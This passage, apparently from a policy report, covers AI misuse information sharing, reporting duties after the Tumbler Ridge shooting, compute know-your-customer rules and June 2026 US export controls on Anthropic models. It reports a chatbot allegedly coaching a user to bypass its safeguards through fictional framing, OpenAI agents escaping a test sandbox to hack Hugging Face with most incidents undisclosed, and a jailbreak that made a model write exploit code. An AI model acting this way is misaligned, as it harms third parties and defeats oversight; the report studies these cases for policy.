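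This protection lapsed on 30 September 2025 (American Banker, *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*), and Congress has since revived it for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the latest extension would end on 11 December 2026 (*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

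*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and also extend the law. Paul is due to give up the chair next year, which may make a longer renewal easier. If the law lapses again, companies can still share information, but without its protection, and a cautious legal department may tell them to stop.

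Even when in force, the law fits AI misuse imperfectly. It covers threats to computer systems and the data on them, so it applies well to a warning about stolen keys or malware, but probably not to one about propaganda or a suspicious biology project. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so it is unclear whether the law applies to distillation. FDD has asked Congress to amend the law to explicitly cover AI companies that cooperate with one another.

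### Privacy, secrecy and mistakes that spread

Under the GDPR, sending a suspect's email address to another company is a new use of personal data and needs its own legal basis. As with monitoring, this will often be legitimate interests. The regulation also restricts the records that private organisations can keep of criminal offences, so a shared list of "known criminals" would be riskier than a report of what an account did and when. If the recipient is outside Europe, the sender must also meet the rules on international transfers.

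Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Rivals can learn from a jailbreak report where a competitor's safeguards are weak, and a report about a large distiller may reveal how much one customer was spending. The Forum acknowledges that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulator's penalty or a lawsuit. A neutral organisation can pass on a warning without the sender's name, but recipients then find it harder to judge how reliable it is.

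Sharing a list of banned accounts makes its errors more serious for the people wrongly listed. Suppose a company shares a list of 1,000 banned accounts, 50 of which belong to innocent people. If nine other firms ban everyone on the list, those 50 people lose access to ten services instead of one. An eleventh firm may then see that ten companies have banned the same person and treat this as overwhelming evidence, even though all ten bans came from the same mistake.

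A successful appeal to the first company doesn't help a user at the others unless they receive the correction. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell every recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Anthropic had shared every ban from the first half of 2026, it would have had to send 42,000 corrections, and each recipient would have had to act on them.

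For this reason, every shared entry needs a source, a date, a confidence level and an expiry date, as in the sample report. Recipients should keep the source attached and count multiple copies of the same report as one piece of evidence. They should also be slower to act on a network address than on a phishing page, because an internet provider may soon reassign the address to someone else.

### The government centre that has not opened

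Operators outside the Forum might have expected help from the US government, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as banking already have ISACs, in which companies exchange warnings about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than a sector, and would probably let AI companies warn one another and brief the government.

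The AI information-sharing centre does not appear to exist. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue". A draft plan was circulating among agencies, with no launch date. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't set up a parallel group, but two months later three of the largest developers announced their own information exchange on distillation. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Research* page presented a report that found the AI sector still lacked information-sharing arrangements that matched its importance, because the government does not formally recognise it as critical infrastructure.

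On 14 July 2026 the US government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws that AI models find, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026). It could pass on news of a flaw in a hospital's database software, but not of a fraudster who has moved to a new chatbot. The White House also has a new AI task force. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA has been absent from public discussion of it, and that experts expect this to hamper its work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

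*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the ISACs that already exist. This is more practical for an operator that belongs to one, at least for hacking and fraud, because the other members know how to act on a phishing address. They may be less sure how to handle a jailbreak, which should go to the model's developer. The marketing company can send its report to the model's developer, the postal service, the payment company and the host of the fake page without joining any sharing group, and the host can take the page down that day.

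## Reporting to police and regulators

The marketing company could choose whom to warn about its fraud ring, but deployers sometimes have to report to public authorities. Different rules apply to the police and to regulators. A deployer usually has to decide whether to tell the police about a dangerous person before anyone has been hurt. The decision whether to tell a regulator about a serious incident usually comes afterwards, and the purpose of reporting is to let the state supervise companies and learn from what went wrong.

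### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people.

OpenAI, which trained and served the model she used, had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers banned her after deciding that she had broken OpenAI's rules. They told nobody outside the company because they had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral to the police.

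Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm on the victims' side, says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account's activity, that some wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed only that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

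The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. It then reported that account to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria in the preceding months. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer someone even if that person has not discussed a target, a method and a time. OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had applied then. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. A deployer that lowers its threshold should review such accounts while it still has the records, because the people it decided not to report are the most likely to meet the new criteria.

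OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

### What courts and governments have done since

Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September the province sued OpenAI in California. Its central claim is that a single telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province also says OpenAI refused to give it the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether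 OpenAI had a duty to call.

The lawsuits may depend partly on ChatGPT's responses to her. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is right, OpenAI's failure began before it decided whether to report her to the police.

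Bill C-34, which Canada's federal government introduced on 10 June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, including by having crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. A protocol might not involve calling the police. One campaigner quoted in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) thought the bill's effect would depend heavily on such details. British Columbia also wants the Criminal Code changed. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies like any other company, according to *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Bill C-34 had not become law by 29 September and appears still to be before Parliament.

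### Where to set the threshold

Many people write about violence to chatbots and very few go on to commit it, so a rule for referring users to police has the same problem with rare events as a classifier. Suppose reviewers at a large service see 20,000 people a year who write about violence in a worrying way, and 20 of them later attack someone. The figures in the table are invented because no deployer has published the real ones.

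| Rule for calling the police | People referred | Future attackers among them | Attackers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stated target, method and time | 200 | 5 | 15 |
| Signs of real intent, with or without a plan | 2,000 | 12 | 8 |
| Any worrying talk of violence | 20,000 | 20 | 0 |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds about 260 referrals for each extra attacker found, while moving from the second to the third adds 2,250. At ten hours of police work per referral, the third rule would occupy nearly 120 full-time officers. They would find nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000 and would soon stop treating the reports as urgent. OpenAI's change resembles a move from the first rule towards the second, where each extra referral is most likely to be useful.

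The civil liberties case rests on the thousands of people in that table who were never going to hurt anyone, including novelists, teenagers showing off and people frightened by their own thoughts. Armed officers at the door can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and the report may stay in a police file long afterwards. OpenAI itself told *The Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people when police arrive unannounced. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, so the company would lose the chance to direct them to help. A deployer with users all over the world also has to decide which police forces to trust, because a low threshold for reporting could expose dissidents in some countries even if it protects schools in Canada.

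Supporters of the victims can answer that a ban protects only the company's service. Reviewers who find someone alarming enough to ban have a warning that the school, neighbours and police lack. If companies wait to report until they know the target, method and time, they will miss attackers who don't tell the model their plans. Supporters can also argue that innocent people can recover from an unnecessary police visit, so it does less harm than failing to prevent a child's murder. California has applied similar reasoning to psychotherapists since its Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which requires them to take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Therapists, though, have met the patient and are trained to judge the risk.

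Both arguments assume something about what the police would do with a report. Nobody has established what officers would have found after a call in June 2025 or what they could lawfully have done about it, so it is unclear whether the call would have prevented an attack more than seven months later. The province's claim about one telephone call may be true, but the ban alone doesn't prove it.

A deployer has options besides staying silent and sending the police. A school that gives pupils an AI tutor can call a parent or its own counsellor, and a university can use its welfare service. A general chatbot company with an email address and a rough location has fewer options, but it can ask the police for a welfare check and send only the passages that worried its reviewers. Such a request seems reasonable when the signs of intent are strong but there is no stated plan.

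### Who can call, and what the law says

If a user reaches the model through another company's product, the developer may have only a hashed user ID, which police cannot use to find the person. Only the application operator can supply a name. The two companies therefore need to agree in advance that a warning about a threat to life will go to someone at the operator who answers the phone at night, and that the operator will call the police.

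American law generally allows, but does not require, a communications provider to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled how far these rules cover conversations with an AI model.

The European Union goes further by requiring hosting services, under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, to inform the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A website builder such as Lovable almost certainly counts as a hosting service, but it is less clear whether a private chat with a model does. The article covers suspected crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones, and it doesn't require evidence of a finished plan. A European operator that copied OpenAI's old threshold could therefore be breaking the law.

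### Images of child sexual abuse

American law leaves providers much less discretion over sexual images of children. An online service provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The provider must report as soon as reasonably possible and then preserve the material for a year. Since 2024, the maximum fine for a first failure to report has been $850,000 for the largest services and $600,000 for others.

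The duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) applies to companies that run a service, whether or not they trained the model, so it can fall on application operators and cloud platforms as well as developers. It covers uploaded photographs and generated images that look real, but not text. Anthropic publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC, according to the Future of Life Institute.

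The law doesn't require anyone to search for the material, so an operator that never looks has nothing to report. Requiring searches could create a constitutional problem, because a company that searches on the government's orders may become the government's agent, and a court might then exclude evidence it found without a warrant. An operator that does find an image should restrict access to it and report it through the CyberTipline. It should not email a copy to the model's developer for advice, because sending the image may itself be a crime.

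### Who must report a serious incident to a regulator

The newer AI laws mostly regulate developers. One of the two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, Article 55, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for these models sets deadlines for the companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 55.

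Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act defines the "provider" as whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, so a software company that builds a hiring tool on a rented model is a provider. The "deployer" is the employer that uses the tool. The provider has to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the employer has to tell the provider and then the authorities. These duties would apply to many application operators, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An ordinary chatbot or marketing tool is usually not high-risk.

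California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier developers by the computing power they use in training. The reporting duty covers all of them, according to the text published by CounselStack, but the law firm O'Melveny says the penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large ones. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

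Companies that offer generative AI services in China must report users' misuse to the authorities, along with the unlawful content it produced, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is the most direct duty to report misuse in the table, but its purpose is largely to control information, and it can be applied to critics of the government as well as fraudsters.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | In force in December 2026? |
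| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed | The same | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Yes, for signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Whoever markets a high-risk system; its business users must pass on what they find | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harm | No, from December 2027 |
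| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Online service providers, including many deployers | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | Yes |
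| China, rules on generative AI | Companies that offer the service | The relevant authorities | No fixed number of days | Yes |

In December 2026, therefore, none of these AI laws in Europe or the United States would require the marketing company from the earlier example, or a cloud platform that only hosted the model, to report the fraud ring.

California's threshold is also very high for misuse. Of the reportable events that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists, the closest to misuse is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who closely supervised a model could probably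 cause enormous losses without triggering the duty to report. The Tumbler Ridge attack, with eight victims, would not have triggered it. A similar attack in Europe might be reportable within ten days under the code, because the AI Act counts deaths that a system indirectly led to.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members share threat information voluntarily, accepts that some incidents should be reportable but wants a narrow definition. It argues that a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. If the definition is vague, companies will interpret it differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports. Short deadlines can force a company to explain an incident before it understands the cause. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

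These are sensible warnings about design, and the table of police referrals shows how quickly a low threshold can overwhelm the people who read the reports. The Forum's other claim, that compulsory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing, has less support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published detailed accounts of misuse in the autumn of 2026, while SB 53 was in force. SB 53 requires so little that this is a weak test of the claim, but the result doesn't support it. American aviation has had both kinds of reporting for decades. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which doesn't punish anyone.

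The best evidence of what a voluntary system leaves out comes from model misbehaviour rather than misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. California's AI law, SB 53, did not require a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

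OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, which counts in favour of voluntary reporting. But California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, and the complaint indicates that it had kept other incidents private. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. The state also alleges that OpenAI is still withholding the full list, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

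If the state's figures are right, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents, and OpenAI chose which ones to disclose. Nobody has comparable figures for misuse, but the incentives are similar. A company benefits from publishing a case in which it stopped a Russian spy, but it would suffer from publishing one in which it banned a user, told no one, and the user later committed murder. The public learned of OpenAI's ban on Van Rootselaar only after the shooting.

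In August, three months before the suit, OpenAI had itself asked California to widen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and it is specific enough to answer most of the Forum's objections. A similar duty for misuse could cover confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure and deaths in which a model gave substantial help, leaving ordinary fraud and blocked requests to voluntary reporting. The duty would need to apply to whoever runs the model as well as to its developer, or it would not cover misuse of open-weight models.

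Deployers with no legal duty to report can already do so in California. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents confidentially.

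## How governments can help keep threat actors out

A deployer that bans a threat actor usually has only an email address, a payment card and some prompts as evidence of who the actor is. A government may also know that the card belongs to a front company controlled by an intelligence service. The government can share that knowledge with deployers, make it legally safer for them to act, or order them to refuse certain customers.

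### Conduct, lists and categories

A government can exclude people by conduct, by listing or by category. Exclusion by conduct covers people who have caused harm, such as the members of Storm-2139 whom Microsoft sued. Exclusion by listing covers people and organisations that officials have named, for example on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Exclusion by category covers everyone of a certain nationality or in a certain country, whatever they have done.

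Suppose a service has 1 million users in one country, 200 of them are threat actors, and half of those 200 already disguise their location. The table uses invented figures to show how differently the three approaches can work.

| Ground for exclusion | Threat actors stopped | Innocent people blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct: investigators close 60 accounts | 57 | 3 |
| Listing: a sanctions list names 20 of the threat actors, and 50 other users share a name with someone on it | 20 | 50, until someone checks |
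| Category: the service blocks the whole country | 100 | Nearly 1 million |

Of these measures, the country ban stops the most threat actors. It also needs no evidence about any of them, so it can work before anyone has done harm, which matters if the first misuse could be catastrophic. But it stops only those who make the least effort to hide. For example, Alibaba ran its distillation campaign even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

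### Measures that leave the decision to firms

The mildest measures help deployers exclude people by conduct and leave the final decision to them.

| Measure | What it requires of deployers | Whom it could stop | Who might suffer wrongly | How threat actors get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat intelligence from agencies | Staff who can receive a tip and search the records | Known groups, especially state-backed ones | Anyone whom a wrong tip describes | New accounts and front companies |
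| Protection from lawsuits over bans and sharing | Good faith and a written reason | Offenders who move between services | Banned customers who can no longer sue | Services that neither share nor check |
| Antitrust guidance | Keeping prices and business plans out of reports | Groups that spread their work over several companies | Customers whom rivals ban on each other's word | Models outside the sharing group |
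| Purchasing conditions | Monitoring, as a term of government contracts | Users of services that sell to governments | Small suppliers that can't afford to comply | Services with no government customers |
| Recognised standards | Following the standard and proving it | People who exploit careless deployers | Honest users, if the standard rewards heavy blocking | Misuse that the standard doesn't cover |

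Threat intelligence is probably the most useful of these against state-backed groups. A deployer can search its records for a front company's name or a network address, but it can do little with a general warning that a foreign intelligence service is interested in AI. Most application operators have no staff with a security clearance, so agencies have to remove classified details before sharing intelligence with them. Agencies should also state how confident they are, because firms can't check the underlying evidence themselves.

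Much of what the US government and the companies agreed in 2026 concerns sending information from companies to the government. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns and to show them its threat reports before publication. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of advanced AI, which could include sharing information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

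Governments could use American banking law as a model for protecting AI deployers from lawsuits when they report misuse. A customer can't successfully sue a bank for reporting suspicious activity to the Treasury, and banks that register with the Treasury may warn each other about suspected money laundering with similar protection. AI deployers have less protection when they share findings, because the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only some kinds of misuse and has lapsed repeatedly.

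Deployers need less help from governments with bans. Their contracts usually let them suspend a customer, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act already shields online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, although courts have not settled how it applies to AI models. A broad new immunity could also remove a wrongly banned customer's last remedy. For instance, the florist who shared a network with the customs-fee ring might have lost a week's sales and had no legal claim. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only deployers that record their reasons, hear appeals and send corrections to everyone they warned.

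The Justice Department can address antitrust concerns about information sharing without a new law. Companies can describe a planned exchange to the department and request a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This would suit a scheme for sharing information about distillation or fraud. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so a banned customer could still sue.

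A government could also use its position as a large customer by buying AI services only from deployers that monitor for misuse, keep adequate logs and have someone on call at night. In 2026, the US government instead proposed contract terms that, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, would let officials use the AI tools they buy however they like.

Governments can encourage firms to be careful by giving legal protection to those that follow a standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, gains a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach. A similar law could protect deployers that follow a standard on misuse. NIST's draft misuse guidelines would be an obvious basis for such a law, but it would need a version that an ordinary business, such as a travel agency, could follow.

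### Checking who rents computing power

In a know-your-customer check, a company verifies who a customer is, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (October 2023), proposed such checks for companies that rent out computing power. The checks were meant to identify who was training powerful models and to close a gap in American export controls that let Chinese companies rent the best chips even though they could not buy them.

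Under the proposal, checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so ordinary customers would be exempt. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim pointed out that a provider can cut off rented access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to recall once sold. Their scheme focused on training models, and it would catch people who misuse a finished model only if they rented very large amounts of computing power.

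The US government was already working on a broader version. In January 2021, after Russian hackers had used cloud services in the SolarWinds break-ins, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules for cloud companies on verifying customers' identities. The work stalled when industry objected, then resumed amid a new concern about AI training, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the draft on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

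Suppose a games studio in Warsaw wants to rent servers from an American cloud company. Two founders own 40% each, and an investor owns the remaining 20%. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required the following steps.

1. The cloud company finds out whether the studio and its owners are American. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply.
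2. It collects the studio's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the network addresses from which the studio manages the account.
3. It identifies anyone who owns at least 25% or exercises substantial control. This covers both founders, but not the investor unless they control the studio in some other way.
4. It verifies these identities with documents, by other methods or both. If it can't, its written procedures determine whether it refuses the account, restricts it or monitors it more closely.
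5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the studio closes the account or last uses it.

Foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in hacking. The Commerce Department could have ordered them to refuse service to particular people or countries.

The draft would have done little about most of the misuse described so far. It covered services that let customers run software they choose, such as rented servers. That definition would exclude chatbots and probably also ready-made models on Bedrock. Even where the rule applied, a thief using a stolen key would appear in the records as its rightful owner. A threat actor could also set up an American company, though the draft required providers to take reasonable care in checking customers' claims to be American. The rule would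 have been more useful against a group that rented servers in its own name to run an open-weight model or host phishing pages.

Allison and Triolo also noted that cloud companies would have to rely on customers to report facts such as their own history of security breaches. The draft depended on emergency powers that could be challenged in court, and foreign governments might resent the United States being able to cut off their companies. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the plan could reinforce American dominance.

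Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none appears to have followed. The draft rested on a 2021 presidential order and a 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) confirms that the emergency behind the 2021 order continues. A summary of the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the draft as pending, completed or withdrawn, though a summary is weak evidence. A House of Representatives (2026) bill, whose text is dated 11 January, would require cloud companies to check whether certain foreign entities are training AI in American data centres. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, would have had less reason to write it if the rule were in force.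 The draft therefore looks dormant, and cloud companies have no duties under it.

### What banking suggests

Banks have decades of experience with identity checks, and the results are discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that moves through the financial system. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) calculated that banks and other businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover from criminals. Neither figure includes crimes that the checks deterred, so both probably understate the benefit.

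In an experiment published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily criminals could use companies to hide their identities. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in the United States performed worse than those in several tax havens. A cloud provider that asks for company documents might therefore receive genuine ones that reveal little about the owner.

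Banks also exclude honest customers. A bank can face a large fine for serving a criminal but rarely pays anything for refusing a charity, so many banks avoid whole groups of customers. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits that worked abroad reported banking problems, most often delayed transfers. AI deployers would have the same incentive if governments fined them for every threat actor they served, and the simplest way to comply would be to refuse everyone from certain countries.

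Checking every user's identity would be expensive for a mass-market chatbot and would exclude some honest people. If 10 million people each took a $1 check and 1% of honest people failed, the deployer would spend $10 million and shut out about 100,000 customers. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, and many of them could not attempt the check.

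Identity checks would probably stop fewer criminals in AI than in banking. A money launderer needs a bank or something like one, but a hacker whom Anthropic refuses can download an open-weight model. Governments would do better to require checks where one bad customer can do the most damage. Checking anyone who buys access in bulk, as the reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts did, would affect few ordinary people. Developers already verify users who want fewer restrictions on hacking or biology.

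### Identity checks for everyone: China

China restricts users based on their conduct, and the state can identify who they are. Its rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before they can publish content. Under its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn them, limit their access or cut them off. It must also keep records and report the activity to the authorities.

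These duties apply to whoever offers the service to the public, so they would cover a travel agency's chat assistant more clearly than most Western AI laws do. China also requires a face scan for a new mobile phone number, which makes it harder for a banned user to return. However, there is a black market in phone cards and bank accounts registered in other people's names, and Chinese police began a national campaign against it in October 2020.

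Chinese law also forbids much political speech, so identity records make it easier to find critics as well as scammers. Foreigners without a Chinese phone number may be unable to register for many services.

Identity rules can be risky in democracies too. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company that ran such sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, partly because there was little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

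### Sanctions lists and export controls

US sanctions already generally bar American deployers from providing services to anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, or to any company at least half owned by listed people. The Treasury can fine deployers that break this rule even if they did not know who the customer was. Deployers can screen the names of corporate customers, but they have no reliable information to screen when users of a free chatbot give only an email address.

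Name matching also produces many errors. The credit agency TransUnion compared only first and last names when it told lenders and shops that a person might be on the list. Because of this, Sergio Ramirez could not buy a car in his own name in 2011. His case, which reached the US Supreme Court, covered 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged in the same way. A deployer can avoid most such mistakes by comparing dates of birth and addresses before it refuses anyone, though a spy with a false name will pass with or without these extra comparisons.

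Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They can also cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Before June 2026, American export controls on AI mostly covered chips. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred.

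### The events of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a voluntary scheme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers that take part may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and officials help choose those partners. The section on the scheme states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. The order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

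Anthropic, acting as both developer and deployer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Cloud platforms also offered Fable. HSF Kramer reports that the company had shown the model to the government beforehand. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

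On 12 June the Commerce Department instructed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule or public consultation. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

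More time would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic could ask its direct customers for passports, but an application operator may send thousands of people's requests through a single API key. The operator knows their email addresses but probably not their nationalities. To obey a nationality rule, every firm between the developer and the user would have to collect users' nationalities, which most of these firms have never needed and which some privacy and employment laws discourage them from collecting.

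The department relaxed the instruction in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, these partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline. HSF Kramer also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

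The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The classifier screened requests by type, regardless of who made them. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality.

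### Was the instruction justified?

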